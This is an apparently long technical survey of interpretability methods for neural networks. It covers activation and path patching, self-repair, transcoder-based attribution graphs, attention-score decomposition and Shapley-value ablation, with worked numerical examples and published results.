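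They tested this simple explanation of the induction heads on 100,000 text excerpts, using a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. They patched every path into the induction heads except those the explanation requires. The explanation scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter and 100% is a perfect match with the original model. Patching whole heads would have shown that the induction heads matter, but not how much of their effect this explanation leaves out.

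The drawback is that the number of paths doubles with every added module. GPT-2 small has 12 attention modules and 12 MLP blocks, and a path can go through or around each, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths before separating heads or token positions. Many researchers therefore patch *edges* instead. An edge carries one component's output to one later component.

### How much the choices matter together

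Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same patching method. They then tested published circuits under different methods. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had ablated everything outside it and reported that 87% of the model's logit difference remained. Miller and colleagues varied the method as follows:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher percentages.
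- Replacing activations with values from random counterfactual sentences gave lower percentages than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token position, not just outside the positions that the circuit specifies, also gave lower percentages.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. When tested in that form, the circuit recovered well over 100% of the logit difference on the median sentence. Averaging the percentages across sentences gave a much higher result than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, partly because a sentence's percentage can be enormous when the full model's logit difference on it is close to zero.

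In the task of naming the sport a famous athlete plays, replacing all of the model's activations with averages left it correct about 33% of the time, which is chance level for three sports. Replacing them with activations from counterfactual prompts left it correct 0% of the time, because the counterfactual athlete always played a different sport and the patch supplied a wrong answer. Both figures are valid, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task, so a circuit's score means little unless the researcher specifies the method.

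### Random replacements

Resampling ablation draws the replacement at random from other inputs. The average over many draws estimates

$$I(n; x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,[\,m(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x'))\,] - m(x)$$

which is the expected change in the metric when the component's value no longer depends on this particular input. This differs from patching in the average value, since the rest of the network is nonlinear. Suppose a component outputs 0 or 2 equally often, and the metric is the amount by which its output exceeds 1, or zero if it does not. Random replacements give metrics of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while the average activation is 1 and gives a metric of 0.

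The pool of inputs determines what the ablation removes. Replacements from other IOI sentences keep whatever those sentences share, whereas replacements from arbitrary text remove much more. The number of draws matters too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and still found substantial differences between them.

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced *causal scrubbing*, which uses random replacements to test a hypothesis about what a component computes. The researcher replaces activations only with values that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. In Miller and colleagues' example, the hypothesis is that a component detects whether a number is even. The researcher patches in the component's activation from another even number, and the output should stay the same. If it changes, the component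 also carries other information that affects the output.

For IOI, a researcher who thinks a head records only the position of the repeated name would replace its activation with one from a sentence that has different names in the same order. The full method tests the role of every component in the circuit and treats each path separately, so it quickly requires too much computation. Path patching is less demanding because the researcher has to claim only which paths matter, not what each component computes.

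### Activations the model never produces

A patched network can reach internal states that no input would cause, even if every value comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that the same can happen with every shape except boxes aligned with the axes.

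Grant and colleagues also built a toy network in which this leads to a wrong conclusion. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The score is the sum of their outputs, and a positive score means class A. To turn class B activations into class A activations, they added the difference between the two class averages. For one activation, this raised the score from 0 to 0.5, which seemed to confirm that this direction carries the class. But the whole increase came from the third unit, which outputs zero on all natural activations.

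Averaging activations is no safer in this network, because both natural class A activations have positive scores but their average has a score of exactly 0. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation produced the expected class in some contexts and a third class in others, so testing too few contexts would have missed the problem.

Grant and colleagues tried three common kinds of intervention in real language models, and all of them produced activations measurably further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. They point out that this alone does not make the results wrong. A change is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel it, or if later layers respond only to a value's sign and the patch doesn't alter that sign. Whether a change matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain, because a change that leaves the final output the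 same may still alter an intermediate step.

Clear evidence that unnatural activations give misleading results comes mainly from toy networks. Zhang and Nanda's results with noise also suggest this in GPT-2 small, though they call that evidence tentative. Matched prompts reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, because a patched run still combines activations from two inputs.

Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which direction in the activations to patch. They add a penalty during training that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. On synthetic data, this cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. The penalty also suppresses harmless differences, and hidden pathways may still become active. Ordinary patching involves no training, so it cannot use the penalty, but researchers can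 still follow their more general advice to report how far the patched activations diverge and to repeat the test in different contexts.

### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues first noticed this in IOI when they removed the name movers and "backup" heads took over. McGrath and colleagues found the same in a 7-billion-parameter language model while studying factual recall. In their examples, when they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later one contributed much more to the right answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

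Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they ablate the head. The direct effect is the amount the head adds to the logit through its own term in the final sum. If a head adds 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

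In one experiment, researchers ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn on 1 million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads, including some in the last layer, the rest of the model compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own effect, so ablating a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit.

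Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation. It divides the final vector by a factor *S* that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor *S′* is smaller and the normalisation amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 15, the direct effect drops from 0.5 to zero, and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The normalisation therefore offsets more than half of the lost direct effect without any other head or neuron responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

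Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally counteract earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When the name movers are ablated in the IOI task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two negative heads.

How to interpret an ablation result depends on the kind of repair. In the neuron example, 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution in normal operation. But if a backup head is inactive until the main head fails, the ablation can show almost no effect even though the main head normally performs the task. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is less serious for finding circuits than it sounds. A few components have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, but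 borderline components may fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

A researcher can reduce the problem by holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation, or by patching only the path from the head to the output. Patching groups of heads can also reveal backup heads that patching one head at a time misses.

### The cost of an exhaustive sweep

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, or about 2.6 million at each token position. A full sweep needs one forward pass per activation for each pair of prompts. At an assumed 100 passes per second, a single pair would take 27 million seconds, or about ten months, and 200 pairs would take 171 years. Using 15 random replacements for each activation would raise that to more than 2,500 years. Starting each run at the patched layer cuts these times by about half, because nothing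 before that layer changes.

The same sweep is practical with larger components. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 pairs takes 72,000 patched runs, or 12 minutes at the same speed. Patching each head separately at each of the 14 token positions in the Mary and John prompt raises that to just under three hours.

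## Tracing contributions by exact arithmetic

An activation patching sweep needs a new run for every component. But part of a transformer's computation is only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, and for that part a researcher can calculate every component's contribution from a single run.

### Splitting a logit into a sum

The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks. To get the logit of a token *t*, the model divides this vector by a normalisation factor *S* and takes the dot product with the token's unembedding vector $u_t$. If *S* stays fixed, both steps can be applied to each term separately:

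$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{S}\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)\cdot u_t = \sum_i \frac{c_i\cdot u_t}{S}$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component *i* at the last token position. *Direct logit attribution* credits each component with its own term. To attribute a logit difference, the researcher replaces $u_t$ with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$.

In an invented model, each vector has two entries and *S* is their root mean square. The unembedding vector for "Mary" is (2, 1).

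| Component | Output | Dot product with (2, 1) | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Attention head | (5, 1) | 11 | 2.75 |
| MLP block | (−2, 2) | −2 | −0.50 |
| Sum | (4, 4) | 12 | 3.00 |

The root mean square of (4, 4) is 4, so each contribution is the dot product divided by 4.

The split is exact, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the head. Suppose the MLP block reads the head's output and would write (0, 0) without it. With *S* held at 4, removing the head lowers the logit by 2.25 instead of 2.75, because the MLP block's −0.50 disappears too. If the model recomputes *S*, the logit stays at 3, because only the embedding (1, 1) remains and *S* becomes 1.

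Direct logit attribution therefore measures a component's direct contribution to the answer and misses its effects through later components. In the IOI circuit, for example, it attributes the S-inhibition heads' indirect effect to the name movers, whose attention those heads change. The method also takes the attention weights and *S* as given, without explaining how the model computed them.

A researcher can trace further back by splitting up the heads' outputs. If she freezes the attention weights at their values from this run, a head only multiplies earlier vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results, so its output is a sum of contributions from earlier components. This stops working at an MLP block, because applying its nonlinear function to a sum doesn't give the same result as applying the function to each term and adding the results.

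### Replacing the MLP blocks

One solution is to replace each MLP block with a *transcoder*, a separately trained network that predicts the block's output from its input. A transcoder has a very large number of units called features, but only a few are active at once. Each active feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the output. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) showed that, for a given input, transcoders and attention outputs together form a strictly linear graph.

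Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at the AI company Anthropic into what they call attribution graphs. They used features partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, whereas many features correspond to one that people can recognise. Their cross-layer transcoder computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

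where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the predicted output of its MLP block. JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

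The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and an error of about 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks gives the *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Part of the difficulty is that each layer's input already contains small errors from earlier layers, so the errors compound.

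Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model once and freeze its attention weights and normalisation factors. To each layer they add an error term, which is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. If one entry of the real output is 5.0 and the features produce 4.4, the error term for that entry is 0.6. Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

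### Building and pruning the graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, error terms and candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight is the sum over all routes from *s* to *t* through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold.

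One of the prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and these feed a "say DAG" feature. With invented numbers, the "say DAG" feature might receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 from the features for D, A and G and −0.2 from an error node, which add up to 1.9.

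The researchers compute the edges into each node with one backward pass, blocking the gradient at every nonlinear step. The remaining computation is linear, so the gradient gives each edge exactly.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They record how much the transcoder failed to reproduce but not where that error came from, so the trace ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

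$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If one feature supplies 50% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of a logit's input, the path from the first feature through the second to the logit has a strength of 20%. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

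The pruned graph is no longer an exact account because the missing edges leave the sums incomplete. Taking absolute values also means that a positive and a negative path count as two strong influences even if they cancel. Researchers also group similar features into "supernodes" by hand, since no automatic method worked well enough.

### Checking the graph against the original model

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. For example, suppose a model computes *x* times *x*, and *x* is 3. Freezing the first factor at 3 turns this into 3*x*, which correctly gives 9. If *x* changes to 4, the frozen version gives 12, but the model gives 16. Researchers therefore have to change something in the original model and check whether the graph predicted the result.

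Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" shows one set of paths that computes the approximate size of the answer and another that computes the last digit. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 6, the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it were adding 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if it were adding 6 to 6.

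These interventions are weaker tests than they look. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights frozen in the original model too, which nearly guarantees that a direct edge will pass the test, so only the indirect effects further along the graph are informative. They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal value to change the model's answer. They suspect that such interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely even when the features play the roles shown in the graph.

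They also report several broader measures for the 18-layer model:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness: share of the inputs to nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, that does not come from error nodes | 0.80 on one example graph |
| Replacement score: share of the influence on the output that runs from the embeddings through features all the way | 0.61 on the same graph |
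| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Cosine similarity between the effects of the same disturbance in the local replacement model and the original | About 0.8 one layer later, falling over further layers |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the predicted and actual changes. Over many layers, the sizes of the changes diverge even more than their directions. This comparison also froze attention in the original model, so it leaves out any mismatch that arises when attention can change. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but seemed slightly less faithful on this test. Lower reconstruction error alone therefore does not show that a graph describes the original mechanism more accurately.

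### Results from other implementations

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models and described the graphs as partially revealing the steps behind an output. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than those in Anthropic's example, but the models, prompts and transcoders differ. The same transcoders explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so a graph can score well even when the transcoder leaves much of that variance unexplained.

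Replacing every MLP block without error terms is a harder test. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this with all 32 MLP blocks it studied in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The altered model kept the composition, style and placement of objects, but got textures, small objects and sharp edges wrong. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost normally when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at every token. Both results are consistent with the 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues found in a language model.

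### The same output by a different route

A more basic objection is that a transcoder could predict every MLP output perfectly and still compute it by a different mechanism than the MLP does. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a one-layer model that computes absolute values, using one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones. If one input is very common in the training data, for example, a transcoder could gain by devoting a feature to that input alone.

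Training particularly rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping intermediate steps. Suppose a model detects "Copenhagen" in layer 1 and uses this in layer 3 to produce "Denmark". A single cross-layer feature can detect "Copenhagen" and write "Denmark" directly into layer 3. This replaces two active features with one, which reduces the penalty on active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true mechanism was known. The transcoders could replace multi-step circuits with sums of single-step circuits that matched the model's behaviour but not its mechanism.

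Ameisen and colleagues found a similar effect in their own graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders restricted to a single layer each produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. They accept that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful here if the original model works as the single-layer graph shows. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, though, with an average path length of 2.3 instead of 3.7.

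They also give cases in which the graphs fail outright. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be the cause. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer requires knowing why its features for being unable to answer were inactive. The researchers found such features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

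Some features are too specific to serve as explanations. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

### Explaining attention

Freezing attention can remove the most important part of the explanation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

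Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score for two token positions is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If both vectors are sums of features plus a constant and an error, the score is a sum with one term for every pair. In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the second "Mary" has features for the name and for aunts and uncles. "Sue" has features for following "Mary" and for being an aunt's or uncle's name. Two of the four pairings contribute strongly, Mary with after-Mary and aunt with aunt, while the cross terms contribute little.

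To test this on the Sally prompt, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally", but only in the calculation that determines where certain heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

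The sum is exact for the score, but the softmax then normalises scores across all positions. A position can therefore receive more attention simply because another's score fell, and the method cannot find such cases automatically. The number of routes through attention heads also grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at every layer instead. This limits each edge to one attention layer, but contributions through the MLP blocks are no longer linear.

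The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and the MLP blocks with sparse features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Kamath and colleagues had tried related replacements for attention and found that errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

### Tracing attention in one forward pass

ACC++, the method behind *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, works with the original model's weights and needs no trained replacement or counterfactual prompt. It builds on earlier research such as *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), which traced parts of the IOI circuit and found redundant paths.

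The researcher starts with one head that attends from one token to another. Singular value decomposition splits the head's matrix into pairs of directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each pair works as a channel that raises the score, with strength $\sigma_k$, when the attending token's vector points along $u_k$ and the other token's vector points along $v_k$. The attending token's vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score splits exactly into one term for each combination of component and channel. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, with 108 earlier heads, nine MLP blocks, an embedding and 64 channels, this gives about 7,500 terms.

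ACC++ next ranks the terms with a gradient method and removes them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked and recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. It does the same for the token that receives the attention. It then traces the components whose terms it removed, starting from those with a direct effect on the answer's logit.

An IOI trace in GPT-2 small has 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for the method's predecessor, which used a linear substitute for the softmax. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. The traces also suggest why IOI circuits differ between prompt formats. When the recipient's name comes second, one name mover head responds to a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When that name comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.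 A statistical test found 63% of the signals interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A language model both wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals.

The arithmetic is exact only up to the attention score. The final selection depends on a threshold that the authors set by a rule of thumb, and removing terms in order of rank doesn't guarantee the smallest set. ACC++ also cannot trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. Each removal changes the input to just one head, so it shows why that head attended where it did but not whether this affected the answer. The authors tested for effects on the answer separately by ablating some of the signals in the model, which often measurably changed IOI performance.

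Two different traces don't prove that the model used two different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a patching algorithm, not ACC++, to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They used common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with one group of words also worked on the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

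## Sampling sets of components

A patching sweep measures components one at a time, so its results are misleading when components can substitute for each other or work only in combination. To see how components combine, a researcher has to ablate them in sets, sampling from the many possible ones.

### Two components

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and the metric is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. In the OR case, either component is enough to produce the behaviour, while the AND case requires both.

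| Components left in place | Metric, OR case | Metric, AND case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Removing one component at a time gives A and B each an effect of zero in the OR case and an effect equal to the whole behaviour in the AND case.

Both cases have counterparts in real models. The name movers and backup heads in the IOI circuit resemble an OR, and the mechanism that van Dort and Heuss found for citations resembles an AND.

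### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a neural network, the players are the components, and $v(S)$ is the metric when the components in the set *S* work normally and all the others are ablated. Start with everything ablated, restore the components one by one in some order, and record how much each one raises the metric. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

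$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* components, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before component *i*.

Two components can be ordered in only two ways. In the OR case, whichever comes first raises the metric from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. In the AND case, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, A and B each get one half in both cases.

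The Shapley value therefore shares the credit sensibly in both cases, but the values are the same in both. A developer who wants to disable the behaviour cannot tell from them whether she has to remove both components, as in the OR case, or only one, as in the AND case.

Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference in $v$ between the intact network and the fully ablated one. They therefore have a fixed total, like a software profile and unlike the effects of patching single components. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the total would be 3.68, the average drop in the logit difference when Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced all of them.

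With very few players, a researcher can compute the values exactly. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its query, key and value channels, which makes three players and eight combinations. For each combination, the head runs with some channels taken from the clean prompt and the others from the corrupted one. The query's share is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(Q) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(QK) - v(K)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(QV) - v(V)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(QKV) - v(KV)\big]$$

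Ten components have 1,024 combinations and 20 have about a million, so exact computation soon becomes impossible.

### Random orders

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty in lesion experiments, where damage to one brain region may leave an animal's behaviour unchanged because another region takes over. In 2004, Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates the contribution of each region or neuron from experiments that disable several at once. They tried it on a computer model of a neural circuit and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of the brain.

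Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders of the components. For each order, they remove the components one by one and record how much the metric drops at each step. They then average each component's drops across the orders. Removing components in a random order is equivalent to adding them in the reverse order, which is also random.

This estimator is unbiased because, in a random order, the components before component *i* form each set *S* with the probability that the formula gives *S*. The expected value of a single recorded contribution is therefore the Shapley value. The standard error after *t* orders is $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the component's contribution across orders. In the OR case, the contribution is 0 or 1 equally often, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

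Going through the heads of GPT-2 small in one order takes 144 runs. Using 100 orders on each of 500 prompts takes 7.2 million runs, or 20 hours at 100 runs per second. A researcher who only wants the average over prompts can draw a single new order for each prompt, which takes 72,000 runs, or 12 minutes, no more than a sweep of single heads. The estimate is still unbiased, but its error includes the variation between prompts as well as between orders.

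### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this to image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. Their components were convolutional filters, which each detect one pattern across the whole image. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. Their largest network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, so one complete ordering would take more than 17,000 evaluations.

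The algorithm skipped most of the removals by stopping early. Once around 10% of its filters have been removed at random, Inception-v3 hardly works, and removing more makes little difference. When accuracy fell below a threshold, the algorithm therefore recorded a contribution of zero for every remaining filter in that order. Most orders ended before 1,500 removals.

This introduces some bias, because the true contributions in a broken network are not exactly zero. The bias should be small for most filters. The paper's appendices give both 10% and 20% as the threshold. Even at 20%, the omitted contributions in any one order total less than 0.20, spread over more than 15,000 filters.

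The other saving came from deciding where to spend samples. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 most important filters, and did not need an accurate value for every filter. They treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each filter, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval from the empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the average satisfies

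$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\hat\sigma_i^2}{t_i}} + \frac{7R\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,(t_i-1)}$$

where $t_i$ is the number of samples for the filter, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ their variance and *R* the range that a contribution can cover, which they set to 1. After each order, the algorithm continues to sample only those filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value, allowing for a small tolerance. Filters that are clearly above or below it need no further measurements.

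On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain random-order sampling needed. Plain sampling used on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, largely because of the bound. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the bound's second term alone stays above the tolerance of 0.0001 until about 86,000 samples, even for a filter whose contribution never varies.

The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the bound is pessimistic, since the estimates were more accurate than it guaranteed. But the reference values also came from sampling, so the comparison shows that the faster algorithm agrees with the slower one, and could not reveal an error that both share.

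They then removed the filters with the highest values from Inception-v3:

| Filters removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | About chance |
| 20 chosen at random | Unchanged |

Thirty filters are less than 0.2% of those in the network. Ranking filters by neuron conductance, a gradient method, meant removing twice as many to do the same damage. Ghorbani and Zou's ranking was also better at finding filters that matter to one class of image than a ranking by how much performance drops when each filter is removed alone.

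These tests show that the ranking finds filters the network depends on, but not that the remaining filters are unimportant, because a network can fail when it loses any one of several necessary parts. Ablating many filters together may also produce unnatural activations that themselves impair the network.

The ranking also depends on the metric. Ghorbani and Zou computed a second set of values for Inception-v3, using a metric that rose with the success of adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly to make the network misclassify it. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the values for ordinary accuracy. Removing the 16 filters most useful to the attacker cut the original attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%.

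Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, reuse the estimator with both shortcuts. They rank the filters of another image classifier, ResNet-18, and freeze the most important ones after each task so that the network does not forget that task while learning the next.

### Stopping halfway

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) applied the method to attention heads. They looked for heads in XLM-R, a multilingual language model, that reduce its performance in a particular language. They gave each of the 144 heads a gate that could switch it off, and measured accuracy on 512 examples.

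Held and Yang stop sampling each order when fewer than half of the heads remain, which halves the number of runs per order from 144 to about 72. Stopping early also changes the quantity they estimate. Ghorbani and Zou stopped when further contributions had become negligible, so they were still approximating the Shapley value. Held and Yang stop at a fixed point whether or not later contributions are negligible. They say they do this to bias the estimates towards the effect of heads when most of the network is present.

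The two-component example shows how much stopping early can change the estimates. A and B are now two of many heads, and the others have no effect on the behaviour. When a random order reaches A, a share *u* of the other heads has already been removed, so B is gone with probability *u*. In the OR case, removing A changes the behaviour only if B is gone, so A's average contribution at that point is *u*. In the AND case, removing A changes the behaviour only if B is still there, so the average is 1 − *u*. Over a complete order, *u* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and both averages are 0.5. If each order stops halfway, *u* runs only from 0 to 0.5, and the average measured contribution is 0.25 in the OR case and 0.75 in the AND case.

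0.25 and 0.75 are the correct answers to the changed question, so sampling more orders would not bring them back to 0.5. The changed question suits Held and Yang's goal of removing a few harmful heads from a mostly intact model.

They removed every head whose confidence interval lay entirely below zero, without retraining the model. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed four to nine heads, depending on the language. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.1% in English and from 73.5% to 77.2% in Chinese. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads usually lowered accuracy.

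The largest gain was on identifying parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing heads at random also raised accuracy, to 55.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. Three separate runs of the estimator picked the same harmful heads, which indicates low variance.

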